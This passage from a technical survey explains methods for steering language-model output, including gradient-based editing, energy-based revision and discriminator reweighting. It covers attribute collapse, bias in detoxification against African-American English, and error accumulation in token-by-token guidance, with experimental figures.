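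A larger step size makes this worse. Dathathri and colleagues used a list of scientific words to steer GPT-2's continuations of "The potato" and raised the step size, α. At 0.005 the text was still an ordinary description of a vegetable. Between 0.01 and 0.04 it was about potato research and mostly readable. At 0.05 it began a sentence about a laboratory and then repeated the word "experiment" without end. This attribute collapse occurs because the word-list score is highest when every next token is certain to be on the list, so a loop of one listed word is nearly optimal.

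The classifier also gives poor guidance. It learned from complete sentences, but PPLM applies it to text that may be only three words long. It is also unreliable on complete texts. About a third of GPT-2's unedited texts were negative, so ten drafts should usually include a negative one, yet the draft the classifier ranked highest was negative only 54.8 per cent of the time. Madotto, Ishii and colleagues (2020), in *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models*, trained the same kind of classifier on the same film-review data, using the hidden states of another model. Its F1 score, a standard accuracy measure, was 77.7 on its training sentences and 47.0 on new ones. The task has five grades of sentiment, and the best system of the time scored only 55.5, but the drop shows that much of what the classifier had learned did not carry over to new sentences. On news topics, a similar classifier scored 90.7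 on new texts.

The blended next token also introduces error. A mixture of "magnificent" and "stolen" is not the embedding of any word. The method should use the average of the classifier's scores for the separate continuations, but it computes one score for the average continuation. For a network with many layers, these can differ widely. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is biased. They chose it because the alternatives, which sample actual tokens or approximate doing so, would have taken longer to converge.

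Edits also accumulate, because the changed keys and values stay in the cache and the program alters them again at the next token. Dathathri and colleagues describe this as a gradual reinterpretation of the past. After many tokens, the model may be continuing a text that differs considerably from the words actually written. In their examples with science words at α = 0.03, editing at every token led to endless loops of "experiment" or "science", which largely disappeared when the program stopped editing after 20 tokens.

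Editing the context can help when the context causes the unwanted output. Some nonsense strings, found by an automated search, make GPT-2 produce racist text. After such strings, 63.6 per cent of the unmodified model's texts were toxic, and using a toxicity classifier to steer the model away from toxic text reduced this to 4.6 per cent. The effect was small and inconsistent with ordinary openings that named an ethnic or religious group. The share of toxic texts fell from 10 to 6 per cent and from 12 to 4 per cent for two of the groups, and rose from 8 to 10 per cent for the third.

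### The computing cost, and training a model on PPLM's output

Each gradient step requires a forward and a backward pass through the model, and PPLM takes several steps for every token. Madotto and colleagues timed it with DialoGPT, a relative of GPT-2 trained on Reddit conversations. On one graphics card, PPLM took 148.5 seconds per token, so a 20-token reply would take almost 50 minutes. The extra passes alone would make generation only tens of times slower, so their settings or software must account for part of this figure. Even that smaller slowdown is a problem for a chatbot.

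Their remedy was to use PPLM only once, to generate replies with a given attribute, and then train *adapters* on those replies. Adapters are small layers inserted into a frozen model, and here they had less than 1.5 per cent as many parameters as the model. The adapted model generates replies with the attribute at 0.123 seconds per token, with no gradient steps.

The adapters did better than PPLM, the method that had produced their training data. When both used the best of ten drafts, an external classifier found the attribute in 70.0 per cent of the adapters' replies and 49.5 per cent of PPLM's. Perplexity was 41.6 with adapters, 45.9 with PPLM and 39.6 for the unmodified model. Human judges also found the attribute more consistently in the adapters' replies, and noticed no significant difference in how human the replies seemed. The adapters probably did better because training on many replies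 captures what the replies have in common, such as a positive vocabulary, and averages out the quirks of individual edits.

This made the replies less varied. The distinct-1 score fell from 0.24 to 0.17, and the adapters relied on a few stock words, such as "horrible", "terrible" and "worst" for negative replies, even where these didn't suit the conversation. Adapters also lose much of what made PPLM attractive, because each new attribute needs another round of generation and training, and users can no longer adjust the step size for each request.

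### Revising a whole text

PPLM fixes each token before generating the next. It cannot revise the start of a sentence to fit the end, although many conditions concern the text as a whole. Another group of methods starts with a complete draft of fixed length and revises every position many times.

These methods describe the wanted text with an *energy function*, a score that is low for good texts. For one attribute it could be

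E(x) = −λ₁ · log p(x) − λ₂ · log p(a|x)

The goal is to sample texts with probability proportional to exp(−E(x)), which equals p(x)^λ₁ · p(a|x)^λ₂. If both weights are 1, this is the target distribution. Raising λ₂ alone has the same effect as raising ω.

To draw from it, they use *Langevin dynamics*, which combines gradient steps with random noise:

x ← x − η · ∇E(x) + noise

The noise keeps the procedure from getting stuck at the nearest low-energy text. With the right amount of noise and small enough steps, its samples eventually follow the intended distribution. This guarantee holds for continuous quantities, such as the brightness of a pixel. Text is made of separate tokens, with nothing between "joy" and "dull", so each method needs a continuous substitute.

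*COLD Decoding* (Qin, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) gave every position a logit for each entry in the vocabulary and revised these logits for 2,000 steps. Taking the highest final logit at each position produced text with fluency problems, because the other conditions had outweighed the fluency term. COLD instead works from left to right, and at each position it selects the token with the highest revised logit from the k tokens that GPT-2 ranks as most probable.

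One experiment with COLD, in which it wrote a sentence linking the start of a story to its end, shows how conditions can conflict. Several terms in the energy function steered the sentence towards the ending. Without the term that made the ending predictable from the new sentence, judges' ratings of grammar rose from 4.17 to 4.61 out of 5, while overall coherence slipped from 2.83 to 2.77. On another task, COLD included 94.5 per cent of the required keywords, compared with 91.0 per cent for a search method designed for keywords, but it scored 2.07 out of 3 for fluency, compared with 2.53 for the search method.

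MuCoLa, a method by Kumar and colleagues, revises embeddings instead of sets of logits, which are much longer, and after each step it moves every vector to the nearest embedding of a real token. This prevents most of the garbling described above. MuCoLa also replaces fixed weights with thresholds, so a user might require a toxicity probability below 0.01. While the text violates the threshold, the weight on that condition keeps growing. Once the text satisfies it, the weight shrinks to zero, leaving only −log p(x). A threshold makes the attribute yes-or-no, and the first section explained why a stronger push should bring no benefit for such attributes.

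This worked well for reducing toxicity. GPT-2 Large produced at least one toxic text in 25 attempts for 52.0 per cent of the openings, and MuCoLa did so for 8.8 per cent, while perplexity rose from 25.5 to 29.9. DExperts did worse on both measures, with 11.8 per cent and a perplexity of 38.2. The sentiment results, however, cast doubt on Kumar and colleagues' conclusion that their method does not trade fluency for control. The share of positive texts rose from 61.3 to 96.0 per cent and perplexity fell from the uncontrolled model's 38.6 to 28.9, but the share of distinct three-word sequences also fell, from 0.88 to 0.74. Many of the 50-token texts ended in repetition. The method was also 15 to 20 times slower than ordinary generation.

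Neither method samples from the distribution its energy function defines. *Structured Voronoi Sampling* (2023) points out that MuCoLa's energy is defined only at the embeddings of real tokens, and that moving the vectors back to those points after every step invalidates the guarantee. COLD's energy is also defined between those points, but *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (2023) argues that the resulting distribution can be very different from the one over real texts, or even unrelated to it. In practice, both methods search for low-energy text with some randomness, and they find texts that include the loops to which language models assign high probability.

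### Tuned biases and discrete revisions

A further weakness of COLD and MuCoLa is that they revise all positions together, so a change to one word may leave its neighbours out of step. Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023), in *BOLT*, kept the repeated revision but had the language model write every draft from left to right. BOLT adds an adjustable vector of biases to the logits at each position:

logitsₜ = model's logitsₜ + (1 − t/L) · biasₜ

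Here t is the position and L the length of the text. BOLT generates a whole draft, computes its energy, adjusts all the biases by gradient descent and generates again. The factor 1 − t/L weakens the biases towards the end, because earlier biases already affect later words through the text generated in between. Choosing a token is a discrete step with no gradient, so BOLT uses the common workaround of generating with the chosen token but calculating the gradient as if the choice had been a smooth function of the logits.

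Human judges compared sentiment-controlled texts from BOLT, MuCoLa and a third method. They rated BOLT's text the most fluent in 74.4 per cent of cases and MuCoLa's in 10.0 per cent. One MuCoLa text, for example, ended in "very, very, very, very". MuCoLa controlled sentiment somewhat better, with 65.0 per cent of its texts conveying the right sentiment, against 56.7 per cent of BOLT's. BOLT generated 13.8 tokens per second, 17 times as many as MuCoLa.

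BOLT's advantage shrinks when conditions are hard to meet. With an average of 4.5 required keywords per sentence, it needed more rounds of adjustment, and its perplexity rose to 34.6, above MuCoLa's 25.9 and COLD's 18.6. Repetition partly explains COLD's low perplexity, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that so much adjustment disrupts the model's own writing.

Pynadath and Zhang (2025), in *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing*, trace the remaining trouble to the continuous substitute for text. Small changes to a vector of biases often change no token at all, and when the authors tracked BOLT over 50 rounds, it altered fewer and fewer words while perplexity worsened. Their method, DAB, works with actual tokens throughout. Alongside the text it maintains a second sequence of the same length, a guide, and alternates between the two:

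1. The model writes a draft, and the program copies it as the starting guide.
2. The gradient of the attribute score gives an estimate, for each position, of how much every token in the vocabulary would improve the score there. The program samples a new guide token at each position, favouring those with high estimates.
3. The model writes a new draft from left to right. At position i, each token v gets its usual logit minus a penalty that grows with its distance from the guide token bᵢ:

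score(v) = logit(v) − w · r · ‖e(v) − e(bᵢ)‖²

Here e is the embedding, w is the control strength, and r is a factor that puts the penalties on the same scale as the logits. After several rounds, the program returns the draft that best meets the condition.

Even a nonsensical guide does little harm, because it never appears in the output. If a guide token fits the sentence badly, the model can choose a word with a similar embedding and a higher logit. The gradient also no longer has to pass through the generation of the draft, so DAB generated 23.2 tokens per second on the authors' hardware, compared with 9.5 for BOLT.

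In the results below, the attribute columns give an external classifier's average probability of positive sentiment and the average toxicity of the most toxic text for each opening. Grammar is a classifier's estimate of how likely a text is to be grammatical.

| | Positive sentiment | Grammar | Worst toxicity | Grammar | Grammar with a required keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLD | 0.670 | 0.731 | 0.266 | 0.667 | 0.205 |
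| MuCoLa | 0.899 | 0.681 | 0.269 | 0.691 | 0.248 |
| BOLT | 0.878 | 0.874 | 0.264 | 0.830 | 0.705 |
| DAB | 0.975 | 0.860 | 0.211 | 0.806 | 0.726 |

DAB controls sentiment and toxicity best, but its grammar scores are one or two hundredths lower than BOLT's. Both methods are much more grammatical than COLD and MuCoLa, especially when a keyword must appear. COLD and MuCoLa included a keyword every time, but usually in ungrammatical text. Letting the model write from left to right evidently improves fluency more than the choice between continuous and discrete steps does.

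The comparison includes no uncontrolled text, so it ranks the methods without showing how much fluency DAB loses. There are also signs of the old problem with classifiers, since the classifier that guided DAB gave its output a 0.992 probability of being positive, while a separate classifier gave 0.894. DAB is not an exact sampler, because it always takes the highest-scoring token when writing a draft, and in choosing the guide it approximates the language model's part of the formula by starting from the current draft. Pynadath and Zhang did not test several conditions at once, the situation in which COLD and BOLT lost fluency.

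Later methods also use gradients but get them from different sources. RE-Control, as described in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025), adds a vector to the model's final hidden state, much as PPLM edits its cache. Instead of a sentence classifier, it uses a *value function*, trained to predict from an unfinished text how good the finished one will be. This addresses one of PPLM's main weaknesses, but training the function took 349,000 prompts in the original experiments. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) builds on DAB and uses gradients from a reward model, a network trained to score whole responses. *GradCuit* (2026) optimises hidden states to improve a model's reasoning on a single problem, and lists PPLM among earlier methods that use extra computation at inference time.

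Classifier gradients are also used with diffusion language models, which normally revise a whole text over many steps. *Don't Let It Fade* (2025) reports a sentiment experiment with 1,000 steps per text, in which perplexity was higher when tokens fluctuated more between steps. The model's updates also tended to undo the classifier's edits by changing the words that mattered most for the sentiment, which lowered the classifier's confidence before its next edit.

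## Reweighting next-token probabilities with a discriminator

Gradient methods change the computation that leads to the next-token probabilities. A discriminator can also act one step later, after the model has computed those probabilities and before the program samples from them. The program multiplies each candidate's probability by a power of its score and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

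new p(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) ∝ p(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) · s(x₁…xₜ)^ω

The score s is high if the candidate xₜ makes the attribute more likely, and ω is the control strength. If s is the true probability that the finished text will have the attribute, and ω is 1, the reweighted distribution is the token-by-token form of the target distribution.

The rule needs no gradients or hidden states, so it works with any model that reports its token probabilities. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) used it to make GPT-3 less toxic, although OpenAI's interface returned only the 100 most probable tokens at each step. Computing s is the hard part, because each step requires scores for many possible next tokens.

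### A classifier of unfinished text

FUDGE, Yang and Klein's method, trains a separate classifier on texts labelled for the attribute. Every prefix of a text becomes a training example with the full text's label, so a formal letter of 100 tokens yields 100 examples, all labelled formal. The classifier thus learns to predict from a text's opening words whether the full text will have the attribute.

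Forecasting lets FUDGE choose words that help it meet a condition later in the text. In one couplet, the second line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. After seven syllables, FUDGE could have written "clear" at once, but it wrote "pretty" first, and the line ended "That's pretty clear". In a text about space, it described a mysterious ship that would land on Earth. The word "ship" was not on the list of space words, but it led naturally to "Earth", which was. PPLM's word-list score, by contrast, depends only on the next token.

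The training texts also affect how accurately a classifier can guide generation. Exact conditioning requires the probability that the *base model's* continuation will have the attribute. A classifier trained on human text gives a rougher estimate of this, because the probability may differ for a human writer's continuation. For couplets and topics, Yang and Klein trained on ten million texts generated by GPT-2 itself, so their classifiers learned what GPT-2 tends to write next.

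The main drawback is that the classifier must evaluate each candidate separately. FUDGE uses a small network and scores only the 200 tokens that the base model ranks highest. Scoring 100 or 400 instead made little difference to topic control. *ECO Decoding* (Shin, Kim and Ko, 2025) describes a later method, Director, which avoids the separate evaluations by adding to the language model a second output layer that scores the whole vocabulary at once.

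### Bayes' rule with two control codes

GeDi obtains its scores from a language model. Krause and colleagues fine-tuned a small model with one control code before texts that have the attribute and an opposite code before texts that lack it. To score candidates, the program runs this guide twice on the text so far, once with each code. The two passes give the probability of every token in the vocabulary under both codes, and Bayes' rule converts these into a score. If both kinds of text are equally common,

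s(x₁…xₜ) = P₊(x₁…xₜ) / (P₊(x₁…xₜ) + P₋(x₁…xₜ))

where P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities of the text under the two codes. An ordinary classifier would need a separate pass for every token in the vocabulary. Krause and colleagues put the saving at roughly ten-thousandfold.

Comparing the two codes also cancels whatever they share. A guide trained on film reviews gives "cinematic" a high probability under both codes, so the word gains no advantage. When two versions of the film-review model directly wrote positive continuations of book-chapter openings, judges thought that 55 and 61 per cent of the continuations, respectively, resembled film reviews. When GeDi used the same models only to guide GPT-2, the figure was 2 per cent.

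In practice, GeDi departs from Bayes' rule in several ways. It raises P₊ and P₋ to the power α/t, where t is the length of the text and α is a learned number, so each new token counts for less as the text grows. If α is 1 and the text so far is neutral, the usual ω = 30 roughly raises the ratio between a new token's two probabilities to the power 7.5 at the second token and 0.75 at the twentieth. GeDi also filters the candidates, keeping every token with a score above 0.8 and enough of the highest-scoring tokens to make up 20 per cent of the reweighted probability.

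A high ω can distort a reasonable score. For example, the guide for avoiding toxicity sometimes made GPT-2 stop mid-sentence. Krause and colleagues suggest that the guide could not classify a text as harmless with confidence until the text had ended. Suppose that ending now scores almost 1 and continuing scores 0.9. This difference hardly matters at ω = 1, but at ω = 30 it makes ending about 24 times more probable relative to continuing. Krause and colleagues fixed the problem by adding a prior assumption that the text is harmless.

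### The ratio of an expert to an anti-expert

DExperts uses two separately fine-tuned language models, an *expert* trained on text with the attribute and an *anti-expert* trained on text with the opposite one. The score is the ratio of their next-token probabilities:

s(x₁…xₜ) = p₊(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) / p₋(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁)

Multiplying probabilities amounts to adding logits, so the program adds ω times the difference between the two models' logits to the base model's logits.

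The DExperts ratio has no upper limit, whereas GeDi's score is a probability and cannot exceed 1. Once a text is clearly positive, GeDi's score is close to 1 for nearly every candidate and the guidance fades, as it would under exact conditioning. DExperts can steer as strongly in the tenth positive sentence as in the first. This is cruder in principle, but in the tests by Liu and colleagues, DExperts generally steered sentiment better than GeDi and produced more fluent text.

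The expert helps even when the aim is only to avoid an attribute. When Liu and colleagues tried reducing toxicity with the anti-expert alone, using the base model in place of the expert, perplexity was 52.0, compared with 32.4 for the full method. Toxic online comments differ from other web text in more than toxicity, so steering away from them probably also steers away from casual writing in general. An expert trained on harmless comments from the same source cancels much of that difference.

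The three methods compare as follows. The slowdowns are relative to the unguided base model, and the two for GeDi come from different experiments.

| | What it trains | Extra work per token | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | A small classifier of unfinished texts | One classifier evaluation per candidate, usually 200 | Under 15 minutes for 420 texts, against a few hours for PPLM |
| GeDi | One language model with two control codes | Two passes through the guide | 1.6 times slower with GPT-2 XL, 2.9 times with GPT-2 Large |
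| DExperts | Two language models | One pass through each | 2.0 to 3.6 times slower, depending on the size of the two models |

In the same test, PPLM was 270 times slower than GPT-2 Large. Training can also take little data and time. The sentiment models for DExperts needed fewer than 5,000 film reviews each and took at most about three minutes to fine-tune on one graphics card. The largest toxicity expert took over 14 hours, but models trained on only about 650 comments each reduced toxicity about as much as GeDi did.

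All three methods require the guide and the base model to divide text into the same tokens. A user can replace the base model without retraining the guide, as long as the new model meets this requirement.

### Why fluency collapses at high strength

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Air-Decoding*, introduced the term *attribute collapse* and illustrated its cause with a guide of GeDi's type and the opening "The painting". The positive model gives "good" a probability of 0.1 and "of" 0.03, while the negative model gives them 0.01 and 0.05. The scores are then

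s(good) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.01) = 0.909

s(of) = 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.05) = 0.375

"The painting of" is a normal way to start a sentence and "The painting good" is not. Suppose that the base model therefore finds "of" 1,000 times likelier. The discriminator favours "good" by a factor of 0.909/0.375, or 2.42. At ω = 1 this changes almost nothing. But the discriminator's factor is multiplied by itself as ω grows, while the base model's factor stays at 1,000. The two words become equally likely when 2.42^ω = 1,000, which gives

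ω = log 1,000 / log 2.42 ≈ 8

The change around this point is abrupt. At ω = 6, the program would write "good" one-fifth as often as "of", and at ω = 10 it would write "good" seven times as often as "of".

The critical value also differs between positions. After "The painting was", the base model might rate a neutral word only three times as probable as "good". With the same scores, "good" would overtake that word at an ω of about 1.2. Positive words would then appear only where they fit for ω between 1.2 and 8, and in both places above 8. A real text has many positions with different critical values, but the same ω applies to all of them.

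The range of usable control strengths can be narrow. Yang and Klein tested a simple baseline that adds a fixed amount to the logit of every word on a topic list. On a list of fantasy words, adding 4, which multiplies a word's probability by 55, left the text reasonably varied, with a distinct-1 score of 0.33. Adding 8, a factor of about 3,000, reduced that score to 0.04 and the grammar score from 0.79 to 0.47. Perplexity improved from 34.7 to 14.5 because the text was mostly repetition. Even the setting of 4, chosen on the fantasy list, produced very repetitive text on the seven topics in the main test.

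FUDGE lost fluency more gradually in the same study. Its strength setting for topics is the number of listed words that should appear later in the text. Raising this from 2 to 8 increased the number of related topic words from 0.49 to 0.76 per text, while the grammar score fell only from 0.79 to 0.74. Unlike a bonus applied only to listed words, FUDGE's forecast raises the probability of many words that could lead to the topic.

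Collapsed text can take different forms. In Zhong and colleagues' examples, GeDi strung together rare words and names, including "Graceland blues" several times, and DExperts repeated variations on "waste of my time". Zhong and colleagues ran GeDi at ω = 160, more than five times its developers' usual setting of 30, so its collapse there doesn't show how it performs at 30.

### Compressing the scores

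Air-Decoding addresses this by replacing each probability p from the two guiding models with −1/ln p before applying Bayes' rule. For the positive model, the 0.1 for "good" becomes 0.434 and the 0.03 for "of" becomes 0.285. For the negative model, the values become 0.217 and 0.334. The new scores are 0.667 for "good" and 0.46 for "of", so the discriminator now favours "good" by a factor of only 1.45. If the base model still prefers "of" by 1,000 to 1, the exponent on the discriminator's score at which "good" overtakes "of" rises from about 8 to about 19.

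| ω | "good" for each "of", original scores | "good" for each "of", compressed scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 0.02 |
| 12 | 41 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 49,000 | 1.6 |

The score no longer estimates the probability of the attribute. If both kinds of text are equally common, a word that is ten times more likely in positive text raises the probability that the text is positive to 0.909, but the score is only 0.667. The transformed values for a vocabulary do not sum to 1, so applying Bayes' rule to them is meaningless. Even with perfect guiding models, ω = 1 therefore no longer gives the target distribution, and in general no other value does either. Users have to find a suitable ω by trial.

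In this example the transformation only postpones the crossing, and dividing ω by 2.4 would have much the same effect. Yet Zhong and colleagues used strengths from 60 to 140 and found that perplexity stayed stable as they raised ω, but kept climbing without the transformation. They did not investigate why the transformation works.

Part of the reason may be its effect on rare words. Suppose a rare word has a probability of one in a million under the positive model and one in a hundred million under the negative one. The original score depends only on the ratio of these probabilities, so the rare word gets 0.99 and ranks above "good". Its compressed score is 0.57, below the 0.667 for "good". The transformation changes the ranking of candidates as well as the gaps between them, and it favours words that are common in positive text over words that are only rarer in negative text.

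Their measurements fit this explanation. At high strength, they compared three lists of 200 tokens: the most probable after reweighting, those the base model ranked highest, and those the discriminator ranked highest. About 10 per cent of the tokens were on all three lists with the transformation, compared with about 1 per cent without it. The drawback is that the text becomes less varied. The share of distinct three-word sequences fell from 0.84 at ω = 10 to 0.79 at ω = 140.

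### Restricting the candidates

A more direct way to keep "good" out of "The painting good" is to remove it from the candidates before the discriminator can promote it. DExperts first applies top-p filtering to the base model's distribution, typically with p = 0.9, and reweights only the tokens that remain, so increasing the control strength cannot bring back an excluded token. Filtering after reweighting would keep the unsuitable tokens that the discriminator had moved to the top.

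The restriction matters a lot in DExperts. With the probabilities in the painting example, its ratio favours "good" over "of" by a factor of 16.7, so "good" would overtake "of" at a strength of only 2.5. Liu and colleagues used 3.2 for sentiment, yet they found a smooth trade-off between sentiment and perplexity for strengths up to 3.4. They chose 3.2 because above it each further gain in sentiment reduced fluency more.

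Control and fluency also depend on how the program chooses candidate tokens. A top-p set shrinks where grammar allows only a few tokens, but a fixed-size set can still include tokens that don't fit. Zhong and colleagues ran DExperts with 200 candidates at a strength of 2.4, and some of its output collapsed. After a very gloomy opening, a narrow set may contain no positive words, so the text stays fluent but doesn't become positive.

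### Varying the strength by position

If each position has its own critical value, the program can adjust ω as it goes. CAT-PAW, the method of Gu and colleagues, multiplies the control strength at each step by a factor f, which depends on how ready the base model is to express the attribute there. In its simplest version,

f = (total probability the base model gives to the attribute's keywords) / τ

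where τ is a fixed threshold. The discriminator acts more strongly where the keywords are already fairly likely and more weakly where they are not. A second version replaces the keyword list with a small trained layer that predicts whether the next word is likely to be relevant to the attribute.

Gu and colleagues demonstrate the idea by steering a text about potatoes towards military topics. After "one of the world's first", GPT-2's most likely continuations were about vegetables and crops. PPLM at high strength forced in "war", and the text soon degenerated into "it was war war for war". With CAT-PAW, the sentence continued with "major crops". The military theme appeared a little later, when the text mentioned the British navy and GPT-2 itself gave "navy" and "army" high probabilities.

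The keyword version of CAT-PAW more than halved the rise in perplexity per unit of positive sentiment for all four methods tested. However, it improves fluency more reliably than sense. One FUDGE text generated with the regulator began "My dog died in a beautiful, easy-going way that my children will cherish". The approach also depends on the base model drifting towards the attribute at some point. If it never does, f stays small and the text isn't steered towards the attribute. Zhong and colleagues report that CAT-PAW works less well at high control strengths.

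Shin and colleagues use *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, instead of keywords. Entropy is low where one token is nearly certain, as with many grammatical words, and higher where several nouns or adjectives would fit. Their method, ECO, computes the entropy e of both the base model's distribution and the discriminator's scores over the leading candidates, and multiplies the exponent of each by

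1 + 1/(1 + e)

This factor is 2 when one token is certain and approaches 1 as the entropy grows, so the base model has more weight where it strongly prefers one token. With Director as the discriminator, ECO raised accuracy on the emotion of chatbot replies by 2.9 percentage points for a model with 176 million parameters, but by only 0.2 points for Llama 2 with 7 billion. Grammar scores barely changed. The gains may be modest because the factor stays between 1 and 2, which limits how far the balance between base model and discriminator can shift.

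### Several attributes at once

To control several attributes, a program can multiply their scores or, equivalently, add the logarithms. Yang and Klein did this for couplets, with separate classifiers for metre, rhyme and the end of the sentence. Multiplication is correct only if the attributes are independent given the text so far. Each score also needs its own strength, so the number of combinations to try grows quickly with the number of attributes. Shin and colleagues note that GeDi and DExperts need a separate language model for each attribute value, which uses memory and slows generation.

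In 2026, Li, Yang and colleagues, in *C3TG*, combined token-level control with small classifiers that judge complete drafts. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 2 for emotion, style, tone, topic and toxicity. To write a draft, the program samples each token from a weighted geometric mean of these models' distributions Qᵢ:

p(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) ∝ ∏ Qᵢ(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁)^(λᵢ/Λ)

λᵢ is the importance of attribute i, and Λ is the sum of the λᵢ. The exponents add up to 1, so no setting can magnify a small advantage the way a large ω does. But the formula contains no opposing models, so it cannot cancel the general style of the training texts as GeDi and DExperts do.

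The small classifiers, which cover 17 attribute values, then score the draft against numerical targets, such as 0.9 for joy and 0.85 for humour. An energy function adds the distance of each score from its target to any change in the attributes that the current revision was meant to preserve. Another copy of Llama 2 turns the largest errors into a written request, for example to strengthen the theme of courage while keeping the meaning. The model rewrites the text in up to three stages per round.

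On a set of short everyday stories, token-level blending alone achieved 65.2 per cent accuracy, and the full method 90.4 per cent. Most of the improvement came from rewriting, although rewriting without the blended first draft reached only 59.4 per cent. A plain written prompt achieved 89.5 per cent. The full method had a clearer advantage when attributes conflicted. When Li and colleagues asked for strong joy and considerable fear in the same story, its scores missed their targets by 0.08 on average, compared with 0.19 for the prompt.

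### Damage from a discriminator's false associations

All these methods rely on the discriminator having learned the attribute itself rather than something that merely accompanies it in the training data. Toxicity data often contain misleading correlations of this kind, and *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) points to two causes. Annotators unfamiliar with African-American English often misjudge it as toxic, and many toxic comments target minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" occur unusually often in them. A classifier trained on such data learns to treat the dialect and the identity words as signs of toxicity.

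To measure the effect, they made GPT-2 less toxic in four ways, using the same set of labelled online comments for each. They fine-tuned it on harmless comments, steered it with PPLM, guided it with GeDi, and filtered its output by keeping the least toxic of ten drafts. They then computed the perplexity of the modified models on harmless tweets by real people. Some tweets were in African-American English, and others expressed the same content in what they call White-Aligned English. A third set mentioned minority identities. Higher perplexity here means the model has become worse at predicting how people write.

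PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in White-Aligned English and by 4.3 on those that mentioned minority identities. Unmodified GPT-2 already had about three times as much perplexity on African-American English as on White-Aligned English, and this ratio grew to almost 400 as Xu and colleagues raised ω, GeDi's control strength. They set ω to 0.3 for their main comparison because the usual value of 30 made perplexity almost infinite.

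The exponent explains why a moderate bias can have such a large effect. Suppose a discriminator gives a dialect word a score of 0.3 and its mainstream equivalent 0.6. This halves the dialect word's relative probability at ω = 1 and divides it by about 1,000 at ω = 10. The discriminator suppressed the harmless word "of" in the painting example, and the same error here affects a whole dialect.

Perplexity on existing tweets could exaggerate the harm to generated text, so Xu and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare the detoxified models' continuations of 100 half-tweets with those of unmodified GPT-2. Every method reduced toxicity, but all except fine-tuning reduced fluency. The losses were consistently greater when the half-tweet was in African-American English. When judging which continuation stayed on topic better, crowdworkers chose GeDi's only half as often for these half-tweets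 as for the others. Some of the overall loss probably arose because the training data were comments and the test used tweets, but that alone would not explain the difference between dialects.

Filtering had the same problem, even though GPT-2 wrote every draft unaided. Its classifier was trained on the same data, and choosing the least toxic of ten drafts by its scores can favour text that avoids the dialect or changes the subject. The study did not test DExperts, but Liu and colleagues trained its toxicity models on comments from the same collection and acknowledge that toxicity classifiers overestimate toxicity in text by or about minorities. Lowering the control strength reduces the damage but does not correct the toxicity scores. To correct them, Xu and colleagues recommend better annotation and training methods that resist false associations, though they considered the methods available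 in 2021 far from perfect.

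## Why errors in token-by-token guidance add up over a text

A discriminator can distort text even without a strong bias like the one against African-American English. Token-by-token guidance uses the discriminator's scores at every step, so small errors can add up to a large one over a long text.

### The value of an unfinished text

The ideal guidance score for an unfinished text is its *value*, V(x₁…xₜ), which is the average attribute score p(a|x) over all the ways the base model might complete it, weighted by their probabilities. If the base model would give "The painting was" a positive ending 28 per cent of the time, the value of those three words is 0.28. The value of a finished text is its attribute score, and the value of an empty text is p(a), the overall rate of the attribute.

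Guidance with exact values multiplies each next-token probability by a ratio of two values:

p(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁, a) = p(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) · V(x₁…xₜ) / V(x₁…xₜ₋₁)

These probabilities sum to 1, because the value of a text is the average of its values after one more token. When the program multiplies the steps together, each value appears once in a numerator and once in the next denominator. All of them cancel except the first and the last:

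p(x) · V(x) / V(empty text) = p(x) · p(a|x) / p(a)

This is the target distribution, so a program that could compute V could sample from it exactly without discarding any drafts. Suppose the base model writes 100 letters, each equally likely to be a, b or c, and the text must not contain c. Rejection sampling would need about 4 × 10¹⁷ drafts on average to get one acceptable text, while guidance with V would produce one in a single draft by picking a or b at random 100 times.

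In practice, programs use an estimate of V, usually learned by a network trained much like FUDGE's classifier. With unlimited data from the base model and a flexible enough network, minimising the squared error would yield V itself, but real estimates contain errors.

### A small error at every step

In Rohatgi and colleagues' example with the three-letter alphabet, the estimate is correct except that it is 10 per cent too high whenever the text so far ends in *a*. At each step, *a* then has a weight of 1.1, *b* has 1 and *c* has 0, so the program picks *a* with probability 1.1/2.1, or 0.524, instead of 0.5.

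The excess of a's grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the random variation in their number grows only with the square root of the length. The last column below gives the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of texts. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no texts in common.

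| Length | Expected a's, target | Expected a's, guided | Gap in standard deviations | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.2 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 523.8 | 1.5 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 4.8 | 0.98 |

A check of the attribute would not reveal this problem, since none of the texts contains c.

High control strength magnifies this error like any other. With exact values, a and b would still be equally likely at ω = 30, but with the 10 per cent error, 95 per cent of the letters are a's.

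The errors accumulate because the estimates no longer cancel. The estimate is 10 per cent too high for a text ending in a and correct for a text ending in b, but in both cases the average estimate after one more letter is 5 per cent too high. An estimate is *consistent* if it always equals the average estimate after one more token. Consistent estimates cancel just as exact values do, leaving only the error at the end of the text.

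Rohatgi and colleagues prove bounds for both cases. If every estimate is within a factor κ of the true value, the total variation distance for a text of H tokens is at most

H · √(2 ln κ) in general, and √(2 ln κ) for consistent estimates.

The general bound is loose. With κ = 1.1, it exceeds 1 from the third token on and so no longer limits the distance, although the actual distance in the example is only 0.19 at 100 tokens. The bound for consistent estimates stays at 0.44 for any length. One way to get consistent estimates is to train a second language model to write text with the attribute and use the ratio of its probabilities to the base model's. But such estimates may be harder to learn, and keeping κ small is difficult because the second model's errors multiply over the text.

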